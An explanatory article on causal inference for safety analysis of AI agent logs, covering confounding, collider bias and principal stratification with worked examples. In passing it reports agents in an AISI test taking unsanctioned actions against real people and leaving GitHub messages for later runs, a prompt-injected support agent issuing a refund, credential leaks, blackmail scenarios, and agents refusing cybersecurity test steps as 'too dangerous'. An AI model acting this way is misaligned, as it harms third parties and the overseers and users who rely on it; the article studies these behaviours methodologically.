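# Causal inference and post hoc stratification in the safety analysis of AI agent runs

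## Agent runs, intermediate behaviour and the questions an analyst can ask

Post hoc stratification means sorting finished records by something that happened partway through and then comparing their outcomes. In the safety analysis of AI agents, the records are *runs* (also called rollouts or trajectories), which are complete sequences of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs, from the prompt to the outcome. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone changed one thing and left everything else alone. When sorting shows that runs containing some behaviour end badly more often, analysts frequently conclude that the behaviour is the cause. Sometimes it is, but sorting alone cannot establish that.

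### What a run contains

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a customer database. The surrounding software, usually called the scaffold, gives the model the task, executes its tool calls and returns the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the tool configuration and any system prompt. During execution, the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives the result, for anywhere from a few steps to thousands. The outputs are the final submission and the grade.

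The outcome of a run is a fact about the environment, and it may differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In safety work, the outcome of interest is usually a harm, such as a leaked password or a deleted table.

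Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as

$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \ldots, (a_n, o_n), y]$$

Here $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is the tool result that follows, and $y$ is an outcome score between 0 and 1. The state $s_k$ is everything the model conditions on when it chooses $a_k$: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. We also call $s_k$ the *prefix* of the run at step $k$. An *intermediate behaviour* is anything the agent does or says after the prompt and before the outcome.

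The action $a_k$ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on $s_k$, which is the main reason the same prompt gives different runs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software samples from them. Always taking the most likely word ("greedy" decoding) would remove most of the variation, but *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed agents almost never run that way. One different word early on can change the command, and therefore the tool result and the prefix for every later step. Even with the sampling temperature at zero, hosted models vary a little. Shah attributes this to floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations changes the last digits, and to the way providers batch requests.

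### From runs to harm rates

Because of this randomness, a safety evaluator runs a task $n$ times, grades each run as harmful ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and reports the fraction of runs that were harmful. That fraction estimates $P(Y = 1)$ for one combination of model, prompt, scaffold, tools and sampling settings.

A small number of runs gives a poor estimate of rare dangerous behaviour, which is what safety analysts care about most. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$). Lin and colleagues therefore search for unlikely branches of a run and compute a safety score, the share of the explored probability that leads to safe endings. On prompts where a single greedy run from each of four models had looked safe, one of the four, Llama-3.1 70B, had an average score of 0.88. A consistently safe model would have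 scored 1.

A harm rate pooled across models can hide large differences between them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (8%). Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). There were none in the other five models' 44 runs.

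The grades also contain errors, because a language model often assigns them. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 synthetic runs, 497 of them labelled unsafe after a human audit, and asked various models for a verdict on each. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but only 68.5% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. Those figures imply that it flagged about 632 runs, so an analyst relying on it would have reported a harm rate of 63% when the audited rate was 49.7%.

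### Grouping runs by what the agent did

An analyst with a collection of finished runs will want to know what the harmful ones have in common. The usual tool is a scanner, which *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines as any automated method for detecting patterns in logs. It may be a keyword search or a second language model with a rubric. The scanner gives each log a set of labels, such as whether the agent refused and whether it mentioned being tested, and the analyst then compares outcomes between runs with different labels.

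In an invented example, a company logs 1,000 runs of a coding agent on assorted requests. The agent opened a file containing credentials in 200 runs, and private data left the company in 60 of them. It did not open the file in the other 800, and private data left the company in 40 of those. The leak rates are 30% and 5%, a risk ratio of 6. The analyst writes that reading the credential file raises the risk of a leak sixfold and recommends blocking access to it. This is a causal claim, and the ratio alone does not support it.

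Even careful researchers sometimes describe a correlation in causal terms. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied scanners to 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. Runs in which the agent fixed one of its own errors midway were between 1.5 and 4 times more likely to succeed, and runs in which it took explicit steps to verify its answer were between 13% and 87% more likely to. The figure caption describes verification as "correlated" with success, but the main text says that agents that verify "increase their likelihood of success". Verification may help, but an agent that has an answer worth checking was probably already doing well, and a stronger model may both check more and solve more. Several of the same researchers, with Kirgis and colleagues, later recommended a stricter approach, which is to compute how common a behaviour is under each outcome, then risk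 ratios with suitable controls, and to avoid causal claims without an experimental or pseudo-experimental design. Researchers also group runs by what a model writes, for example when they compare blackmail rates by whether the model stated that it believed the scenario was real.

### Potential outcomes and a graph with three variables

Let $M = 1$ if the agent reads the credential file and $M = 0$ if it does not. For any given run, write $Y(1)$ for the outcome that would follow if the agent read the file and $Y(0)$ for the outcome that would follow if it did not. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. The effect of the read in that run is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, and the log contains only one of the two terms. (Later steps are random as well, so each term is strictly a probability of harm unless one also fixes every later draw.)

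Averaged over all runs, the effect is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. Grouping delivers something else:

$$E[Y(1) \mid M = 1] - E[Y(0) \mid M = 0]$$

This comparison takes the outcome with a read from one set of runs and the outcome without a read from another. It gives the average causal effect of the read if the two sets have the same potential outcomes on average. A drug trial meets this condition by assigning the drug at random. File reads are not assigned at random, because the agent's choice to read depends on the prefix, which starts with the prompt.

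The notation also assumes that one run's outcome does not depend on what happened in another. This assumption can fail even when runs are in separate containers. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

A causal diagram makes the worry about the prompt explicit. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects:

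```
U ───→ M ───→ Y
│             ↑
└─────────────┘

U = intent behind the prompt
M = agent reads the credential file
Y = harm
```

$U$ is the requester's intent (benign, ambiguous or malicious), whether or not anyone has labelled it. A malicious request makes the agent more likely to open the credential file, so there is an arrow from $U$ to $M$. It can also lead to harm in ways that don't involve the file, so $U$ has an arrow to $Y$ as well. The analyst wants to know the strength of the arrow from $M$ to $Y$. Logs help establish the direction of the arrows, since the prompt comes before the read and the read before the leak. The analyst still has to assume, and defend, which arrows exist and which other variables belong in the diagram.

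In this graph, $U$ is a *confounder*, a common cause of the behaviour under study and the outcome. $M$ is a *mediator*, a variable through which intent produces part of its effect on harm. $Y$ is a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. Selecting runs by the value of a collider creates associations between its causes. Suppose that a leak happens only when the request is malicious or the agent reads the credentials file. A reviewer who opens only the logs of leaking runs will then find a read in every run with a benign request, even if agents with benign requests seldom read the file. $M$ also becomes a collider if something besides intent affects it, such as whether a directory listing shows the file.

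An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happened to take. In Judea Pearl's notation, which both Shah and later writers on agents use, this is $do(M = 1)$. On the graph it deletes the arrow from $U$ to $M$, since intent no longer has any say in whether the read occurs, and leaves the other arrows in place. The difference from ordinary conditioning then comes down to one factor:

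$$P(Y=1 \mid M=1) = \sum_u P(Y=1 \mid M=1, U=u)\, P(U=u \mid M=1)$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(M=1)) = \sum_u P(Y=1 \mid M=1, U=u)\, P(U=u)$$

Both lines average the same harm rates over intents. Conditioning weights them by the mix of intents *among runs that contained a read*, and intervening weights them by the mix among all runs. If malicious requests are overrepresented among the reads, and are more dangerous whatever the agent does with the file, then $P(Y=1 \mid M=1)$ overstates what forcing a read would do. (The formula with the $do$ is right for this graph, where intent is the only confounder. Real runs have others, earlier steps above all.)

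*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies models that make decisions from images. It describes an intervention that replaces the model's written reasoning with a fixed passage before the model answers. In one task, the passage argues for turning right. The images, instructions and model parameters stay the same, and the scene can no longer influence the reasoning text, so a change in the decision has to come from the text. Shah lists five such operations on an agent run: drawing a step again from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and swapping in a different model from some step onward.

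### Four questions and their quantities

People who ask whether a behaviour "matters" may mean any of four questions. Each has its own *estimand*, the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate.

| Question about the credential file | Estimand |
|---|---|
| Which runs are likely to end in a leak? | $P(Y=1 \mid M=m)$, or more generally $P(Y=1 \mid \text{prefix})$ |
| What would happen if the agent never read the file, or always did? | $P(Y=1 \mid do(M=0))$ and $P(Y=1 \mid do(M=1))$ |
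| Which step of this particular run made the difference? | The change in the expected outcome of that run when one step changes and the steps before it stay fixed |
| How much of the effect of a prompt or tool output passes through the read? | The indirect effect through $M$, as against the direct effect that bypasses it |

Deciding whether to block the file requires comparing $P(Y=1 \mid do(M=0))$ with the present harm rate of 10%. The 800 runs without a read leaked 5% of the time, but blocking would lower the overall rate to 5% only if the 200 runs with a read would also leak at that rate once blocked. If many of those 200 began with a malicious request, the agent may well find a password somewhere else. The analyst also needs to specify how the file is blocked. Deleting it and returning a permission error are different interventions, because the error message gives the agent new information.

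Guessing such effects from appearances can go wrong even in harmless settings. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one of the ten documents in a search agent's results list and replayed the run from that point, with the earlier steps unchanged. It reports that static judgements of a document's usefulness do not predict its causal usefulness over several steps.

The question about a particular run is different, since a behaviour can be dangerous on average but irrelevant to the incident being analysed. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a courteous closing message. The refund call does the damage, but the agent made the decision in the step before. Reading the transcript is an unreliable way to find that step. Shah cites the Who&When benchmark,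 on which the best language-model judges identified the right step about 14% of the time.

Human annotators may do much better, but they also judge causes by reading the run. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), annotators mark the "primary causal component" of each finished run, and Li and colleagues had theirs identify the earliest factor that introduced the risk. Neither procedure involves changing the step and running the agent again, so the labels are informed opinions about causes.

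Even with reruns, asking which step "made the difference" can mean more than one thing. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) built an artificial four-step run in which a tool call usually carries out whatever an earlier retrieval step supplied. One rule selects the last step at which redrawing still changes the expected outcome, and it picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs. Another selects the step whose own action made the largest difference when all the later randomness stays fixed, and it picked the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale does not regard either rule as mistaken, which seems right, since the first identifies where the outcome became settled and the second identifies where the difference came from. An incident report should therefore specify which of these it is reporting.

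The last row of the table is about pathways. For example, a poisoned web page might make leaks more common. Guarding the credential file is enough if nearly all of the increase runs through that file, but if most of it bypasses the file, somebody has to filter the web page. The *total effect* of the page includes both routes, and neither a harm rate nor a risk ratio separates them. Mahale points out that a step in an agent run can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, only because it changed what a later step did.

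### Where grouping is the right tool

Grouping runs by an intermediate behaviour is the right approach for prediction. In the example of 1,000 runs, 100 ended in a leak. If a security team has time to read 200 logs and picks them at random, it will find about 20 of the leaks. If it reads the logs of the 200 runs in which the agent opened the credential file, it will find 60. This works whether or not opening the file caused the leaks. Confounding by intent even helps, because it makes opening the file a sign of a malicious request.

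The same logic applies before a run has finished. *Divergent Paths* (2026) presents a model, Precog-RM, that predicts the final outcome from a partial run. During training, the system uses this forecast to decide which runs to continue, and it substitutes the predicted reward for the runs it stops. Such forecasts can become outdated, though. The 30% leak rate among runs with a read reflects the company's current mix of requests and would need to be estimated again for a different set of users.

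Some safety findings need no comparison between groups. Kirgis and colleagues note that if the worry is that a coding agent might delete a production database, a few confirmed incidents may be all the analyst needs, and the effort should go into not missing any.

Analysts also get most of their causal hypotheses from grouping and reading logs. Dubois and colleagues describe a set of cybersecurity tests with unexpectedly low scores. When they read the low-scoring runs, they noticed agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway, so they built a scanner for refusals. Its labels can help analysts choose where to experiment. For example, Dubois and colleagues suggest running the models again on the tasks where a refusal occurred.

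AISI's investigators reached hypotheses of the same kind about their incident, listing several likely contributors. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope, though other agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. The agents also had open internet access and no specific instruction about how to use it. OpenAI's account of the episode also reports the missing instruction as a potential contributing cause, and the logs could hardly support a stronger claim.

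An evaluator could go further by varying the instruction, running the same challenge many times with a sentence that forbids using the internet except to download tools, and many times without that sentence. Because the evaluator chooses the wording, the agent's behaviour cannot influence which version it receives, so a clear difference between the two harm rates would be good evidence that the instruction changes the rate in that test. That difference would be a total effect, and would not show which intermediate behaviours the prohibition changed.

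## How grouping runs by what the agent did misleads

In the earlier credential file example, runs in which the agent read the file leaked six times as often as runs in which it didn't. A gap like that can appear even when the read has no effect. This is easiest to see by inventing a set of runs in which the true effect is zero and grouping them as the analyst did.

### A thousand runs in which the read does nothing

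A company logs 1,000 new runs, half from malicious prompts and half from benign ones. The agent opens the credential file in 80% of the malicious runs and 20% of the benign runs. Harm follows in 50% of the malicious runs and 5% of the benign runs, whether or not the agent opened the file. (When an agent with a malicious request skips the file, it finds another route, such as a password left in a script.)

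| Prompt | Runs with a read | Harmful | Runs without a read | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Benign | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All | 500 | 205 (41%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

An analyst who doesn't know the intent behind each prompt can see only the bottom row, where harm occurred in 41% of runs with a read and 14% of runs without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 22 to 32 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Logging more runs would only narrow the interval around the same 27-point difference.

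Suppose the company blocks the file and nothing else changes. Malicious prompts still lead to harm in 250 of their 500 runs, and benign prompts in 25 of theirs, for the same total of 275 harmful runs as before. An analyst who expected the 14% group's rate of harm to apply to every run would have predicted 140.

The whole gap comes from the mix of prompts. Malicious prompts make up 80% of the runs with a read and 20% of the runs without one, so

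$$0.41 - 0.14 = \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.20)}_{\text{excess of malicious prompts among reads}} \times \underbrace{(0.50 - 0.05)}_{\text{extra harm from malicious prompts}} = 0.27$$

The product would be zero if intent did not affect reading or did not affect harm. If the read itself added 10 points of harm for every prompt, grouping would show a gap of 37 points.

Confounding can also reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Suppose half of all runs have malicious prompts and half have benign ones, and the agent asks a person for confirmation in 80% of the malicious runs and 20% of the benign ones. Suppose also that asking cuts the rate of harm from 50% to 30% for malicious prompts and from 5% to 3% for benign ones. Harm then occurs in 24.6% of the runs in which the agent asked and 14% of the runs in which it didn't. Grouping runs by whether the agent asked makes asking look harmful, even though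 it reduces harm for both kinds of prompt.

The request can strongly affect whether a real agent calls a tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and matching benign requests to summarise the same page. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the benign requests, but for only 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. Harmful intent made fetching less common, the reverse of the credential example, so pooling the two kinds of request can hide an association between fetching and harm. On harmful requests, one of the models, Granite-3.1-8B, gave a harmful response in 68.7% of runs with a fetch and about 22% of runs without. If we add an equal number of benign requests and assume that none of the summaries is harmful, the rates become 21% with a fetch and 22% without.

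### A behaviour that could not have mattered

In one real medical case, researchers could be fairly sure that the behaviour itself had no effect. The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs on men who had survived a heart attack. According to *Coronary Drug Project (CDP)*, the trial's page at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 8,341 men took part. Researchers randomly assigned 1,103 of them to the drug clofibrate and 2,789 to a placebo.

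Clofibrate had little effect overall. Five-year mortality was 18.2% with the drug and 19.4% with the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. In both groups, men who took at least 80% of their medication had lower mortality than men who took less. The rates were 15.0% and 24.6% on clofibrate. In 1980 the researchers published the rates for the placebo group, which were 15.1% and 28.2%. Since the placebo group had a similar gap, the gap among men on clofibrate doesn't show that the drug worked for those who took it.

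A placebo has no active ingredient, so taking it regularly is unlikely to have nearly halved the men's risk of death. The men who took their tablets must have differed from the others in some way that also affected survival. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, but the gap barely changed. Curt Furberg's commentary on the trial, *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (James Lind Library), reports a similar pattern in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. In that trial, 6.1% of good adherers to aspirin and 5.1% of good adherers to placebo died, compared with about 22% of poor adherers in both groups. Furberg also cites a meta-analysis in which good adherers had a little over half the odds of death of poor adherers, whether they were given placebo (odds ratio 0.56) or drug therapy (0.55).

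A later reanalysis of the Coronary Drug Project removed most of the placebo gap by also adjusting for events after the trial began that predicted whether the men kept taking the tablets. Adjusting for starting characteristics alone had missed much of the confounding because some of it arose during the trial. Confounding also arises during agent runs, so adjusting only for their starting conditions misses it too.

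### Many runs of one prompt

Comparing only runs of the same prompt avoids confounding by intent, because it holds intent constant. But the runs can still diverge after the prompt and before the behaviour.

The same table can come from a single prompt, even if reading the file has no effect on harm. For example, an agent could be run 1,000 times on an ambiguous request to get a failing deployment working by tonight. In its opening reasoning, it decides to finish by any available route in 500 runs and to ask for the missing permission in the other 500. If these two plans have the rates that malicious and benign prompts had above, the agent reads the file in 80% of runs under the first plan and 20% under the second, and harm follows in 50% and 5%. Harm then occurs in 41% of the runs where the agent read the file and 14% of the runs where it didn't.

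```
prompt ───→ early plan ───→ read      harm
                 │                     ↑
                 └─────────────────────┘
```

Language models can settle on a course this early. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. For each prompt, each model wrote five chains of thought (the reasoning before an answer) and then five answers from each chain. For some prompts, answers from different chains varied widely between refusal and compliance, while answers from the same chain hardly varied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 among answers from the same chain.

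Sometimes the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model complied. On a prompt about identity theft, a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.98 for compliance over 15 continuations when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Yamaguchi and colleagues chose such prompts because the reasoning made a large difference to the outcome, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome emerged more gradually. The models were also answering questions without tools. Still, an agent's opening sentence usually stays in the prefix of every later step, so it could influence both a file read at step 12 and a leak at step 20.

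Tool results and other people's messages can be confounders too. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist and an internet troll both get the uncivil one, but the therapist steers the conversation back towards politeness while the troll escalates it, so they have very different conversations. Random assignment gives the effect of *being assigned* to the uncivil chatbot, but not the effect of a particular later message, because the traits that shaped the person's earlier messages, and so led to that later one, may also affect the outcome. The same problem arises when an agent interacts with a live user.

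Granite-3.1-8B's 68.7% and 22% therefore need careful interpretation, even though all of those requests were harmful. The model may decline to fetch a page for the same requests it would have refused to help with anyway. If so, forcing it to fetch one would have a smaller effect than the difference between the two figures.

The later a behaviour occurs in a run, the more history can confound it. Step 30 follows 29 actions and their results, and almost no two runs in a log share all of them. To hold the whole history constant, analysts generally have to go back to a saved point in a run and resample from there.

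### Labels and logs that depend on the outcome

Grouping also relies on labels, and a labeller who has seen how a run ended may label its earlier steps differently. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, uses a language model to judge whether the agent refused. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), the judge reads all the assistant's messages from the finished run and marks a refusal if it finds one anywhere. This makes sense because an agent may refuse only after several tool calls. But the judge can often tell from the last messages whether the agent completed the task, and that could affect whether it counts an earlier, half-hearted objection as a refusal.

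An invented example illustrates the size of the problem. In 1,000 runs, the agent ignores a warning 30% of the time, and 20% of runs end in harm whether or not it ignored one. The labeller reads each log to the end, so it sees the outcome, and it marks warnings as ignored more readily when the run ended in harm. In harmful runs, it catches 90% of the ignored warnings but also wrongly marks 20% of the runs that had none. In harmless runs, it catches 60% and wrongly marks 5%.

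| | Marked "ignored a warning" | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 82 | 118 |
| Harmless runs | 172 | 628 |
| Harm rate | 32% | 16% |

The labelling alone makes harm appear twice as common after an ignored warning. Cutting each log off just after the behaviour prevents this, because the labeller can't see the outcome. A label such as "opened the credential file" is safer because a simple search of the tool calls can supply it. Similarly, whoever scores the outcome should not see the behaviour. The evaluator that Yamaguchi and colleagues used to score answers, for example, saw the prompt and the final response but not the reasoning.

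The choice of which logs to keep can distort the analysis even more. Suppose an agent reads the credential file in 20% of 1,000 runs and causes harm in 10%, and that the two are unrelated. To save space, the company keeps a log only if it contains a read or ends in harm, which leaves 280 logs. Of the 200 with a read, 20 ended in harm, which is the true rate of 10%. The other 80 all ended in harm, since otherwise the company would have deleted them. Anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that reading the credential file prevents harm. Retention is a collider here because the read and the harm both cause a log to be kept.

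### Comparing safeguards among the runs that proceed

In the examples so far, the intermediate behaviour was the suspected cause. Analysts also use intermediate behaviour to choose which runs to compare when the suspected cause is something they control, such as a safeguard or the choice of model. Randomising that cause does not prevent bias in this kind of comparison.

Suppose a developer tests a warning that appears before an agent executes a risky command, and randomly chooses which runs get it. Some runs would proceed with or without the warning, some only without it, and some not at all. Runs that stop cause no harm.

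| Type of run | Runs per 100 | Harmful without the safeguard | Harmful with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceeds | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Proceeds only without the safeguard | 40 | 4 (10%) | 0 (all stop) |
| Never proceeds | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **All runs** | 100 | 24 (24%) | 20 (20%) |
| **Runs that proceed** | | 24 of 80 (30%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The safeguard prevents four harmful runs in every 100 and causes none. Yet among runs that proceed, harm rises from 30% to 50%. The warning stopped the runs that were least dangerous, so the ones left over are worse on average. A reviewer who has to check the runs that proceed does need to know that half of them will be harmful. The 50% is just no evidence that the safeguard made anything more dangerous. (It also stops 36 runs that would have done no harm, which is a genuine cost, but a separate one.)

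*AgentHarm* reports a "non-refusal harm score", which averages scores over the runs in which the judge found no refusal. This score reasonably describes how competently a model carries out the harmful tasks it attempts. But if one model refuses all but the mildest tasks and another refuses almost nothing, their scores come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between the scores reflects the tasks as well as the models' competence.

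The results of Nawal and colleagues show how much the choice of group can matter:

| Model | Fetched the page for a harmful request | Harm among runs with a fetch | Harm among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 100.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 78.2% | 55.7% |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% | 76.8% | 69.6% |

Of these three models, Mistral-7B has the highest harm rate in runs with a fetch and Hermes-3 the lowest, but Hermes-3 has the highest rate across all runs. Mistral-7B's 100% is based on only 23 runs, and most of its harm occurred when it answered from memory without fetching a page. Nawal and colleagues recommend the overall rate for this reason. They also argue that harm after a fetch can be compared across models because every model gets the same page for a given request. That controls for the page's content, but each model still chooses which requests to fetch pages for.

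### Why randomisation stops helping

Random assignment balances the two arms before the agent acts, and 40% of the runs in each are of the type that always proceeds. Selecting only the runs that proceed removes this balance. The always-proceed type then makes up half of the selected runs without the safeguard and all of those with it. Whether a run proceeds is a collider, because both the safeguard and the run's type affect it.

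Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, write the resulting error as a formula. Let $T$ be the treatment, $x$ the variable used for selection, $u$ an unmeasured trait, $\tau$ the true effect of the treatment and $\gamma$ the effect of the trait on the outcome. The difference between the arms within the group $x = 1$ is then

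$$\tau + \gamma\,\big(E[u \mid T=1, x=1] - E[u \mid T=0, x=1]\big)$$

For the safeguard, let $x = 1$ if the run proceeds and $u = 1$ if it is the type that always proceeds. The safeguard has no effect on harm once a run proceeds, so $\tau = 0$. The trait raises harm from 10% to 50%, so $\gamma = 0.40$. The result is $0 + 0.40 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.20$, which is the entire rise from 30% to 50%. The formula does not depend on the number of runs, and the error can have either sign and any size.

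Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how misleading this can be. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of a Colorado judge, Allison Eid, and told a random half that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.214 on a four-point scale. They then split the participants by how close they felt to Eid ideologically, which they had asked *after* showing the biography. The Trump endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.257 among people who felt close to Eid and lower it by 0.460 among those who felt distant, and both results were statistically significant.

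The endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so people who still felt close to the judge after reading it were more conservative (4.6 on a seven-point scale) than people who felt close without reading it (3.7). The apparent positive effect came from comparing conservatives with centrists. Controlling for ideological distance in the regression was also misleading, shrinking the estimate to −0.057, which was no longer significant.

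The mistake is common even among specialists. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 (46.7%) conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have affected. Nine conditioned on a variable that the same article showed the treatment had affected.

They advise forming groups only from things measured before the treatment. Testing whether the grouping variable differs between the arms is no substitute, because finding no difference does not prove that there is none. As Blackwell and colleagues discuss, the advice has a drawback for human subjects, since asking people about their politics beforehand can change how they respond to what comes next. Agent evaluators can usually avoid this problem because they can classify each prompt as benign or malicious without the agent seeing the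 classification.

### Principal stratification

Sometimes an analyst wants to know what a safeguard does to runs that proceed, such as whether the warning makes the agent more careful or more reckless with the command. *Principal stratification*, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, gives that question a precise meaning. It sorts runs into four types by whether each would proceed without the safeguard and whether it would proceed with it. Three of the types are the rows of the safeguard table, and the fourth contains runs that would proceed only with the safeguard. Because a run's type depends on what would happen under both conditions, the safeguard cannot change it. Comparing harm with and without the safeguard inside one type is therefore a causal comparison.

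Only the type that always proceeds has a harm rate after proceeding in both conditions. That rate is 50% with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard has no effect there. We cannot tell a run's type from its log alone, because each run happens under only one condition. If we assume that the safeguard never *causes* a run to proceed, which is called monotonicity, then any run that proceeds despite the safeguard is one that always proceeds, and any run that stops without it is one that never does. The other runs are still a mix of types, as *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains for patients who survive or die in a trial. The 80 runs that proceed without the safeguard include 40 that always proceed and 40 that would have stopped with it, but we cannot tell which are which.

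The data do limit what the effect could be. Those 80 runs include 24 harmful ones. The 40 runs that always proceed could account for all 24 or none of them, so their harm rate without the safeguard is between 0% and 60%. With the safeguard their rate is 50%, so its effect on them is somewhere between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 50. If we drop monotonicity, we no longer know even the size of the group, which could be anything from 20 to 40 runs per 100.

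*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives a medical example in which the naive comparison gets the sign of the effect wrong. An invented drug affects both survival and quality of life, and quality of life is defined only for survivors.

| Type of patient | Share | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
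| Survives only with the drug | 40% | 600 | (dies) |
| Survives only without it | 20% | (dies) | 800 |
| Dies either way | 20% | (dies) | (dies) |

Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears to make life worse. But it adds 200 points for the patients who would survive either way. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any effect on those patients between −200 and +200. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that the drug kills no one who would have survived without it, narrows the range to between −150 and 0. That range excludes the correct answer because the drug does kill some people in this example. The same assumption could fail for an agent if a warning mentions a credential file that the agent would not otherwise have noticed.

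Good information from before the treatment can correct the analysis. In Rubin's example, the four types start with clearly different quality of life, and knowing this starting value is enough to recover the whole table. An agent evaluator might look for features of the prompt that predict whether a run will proceed.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these types are. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen discussed the effect of an HIV vaccine on people who would become infected with or without it, and objected that nobody knows who those people are, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra, who had used the method for the main analysis of a major vaccine trial, defended it. The objection seems strong for a decision about whether to deploy a safeguard, because the developer cannot apply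 the safeguard only to runs that would always proceed and can already decide from the overall change from 24% to 20%.

A patient is the same person whichever drug they get, but "the same run without the warning" means little unless the evaluator specifies how the random draws in the two versions correspond. Prompts are easier to classify than runs because an evaluator can try each one with and without the warning. If the agent nearly always does the same thing with a given prompt in each condition, the evaluator can tell which type the prompt is.

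### Stereotyped answers in a Korean model

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) comes close to this ideal. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write in a shorter and less formatted Korean style, then gave it safety training on social bias. Han tested both versions on 8,139 ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, a Korean bias benchmark. These questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown" and naming a person is a mistake.

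After the safety training, stereotyped answers fell from 17.16% to 6.70% of all the ambiguous questions. But a standard measure on such benchmarks counts only the questions the model answered, and the stereotyped share of those rose from 86.23% to 93.04%, which makes the model look more prejudiced. The model had gone from answering about 20% of the questions to about 7%.

Han multiplies two quantities to get that overall rate $S$, the probability $A$ that the model answers and the share $L$ of answers that are stereotyped. A change in $S = A \cdot L$ then splits exactly into two parts:

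$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. For the safety training, the drop in answering contributes about −10.9 points and the higher stereotyped share about +0.5. This decomposition is an algebraic identity, and Han warns against treating the second term as a measure of what the model prefers, since the training also changed which questions the model answered.

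The counts for individual questions show this happening. The earlier version gave stereotyped answers to 1,397 questions. After the safety training, the model declined 827 of those and gave stereotyped answers to only 11 questions that it had previously declined. The two sets of answered questions had a Jaccard index of 0.346, meaning that both versions answered only about a third of the questions that at least one of them answered.

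Because both versions faced the same questions with the temperature at zero, we can pick out the questions that both answered, which is the group that corresponds to "always proceeds". Han's counts put it at 564. On those questions, the stereotyped share was 93.4% before the safety training and 92.9% after, so it did not rise at all. Among the questions that dropped out, the share had been about 82%, and losing them pushed up the average of what remained. (None of this shows how the model would respond if something forced it to answer the questions it now declines.)

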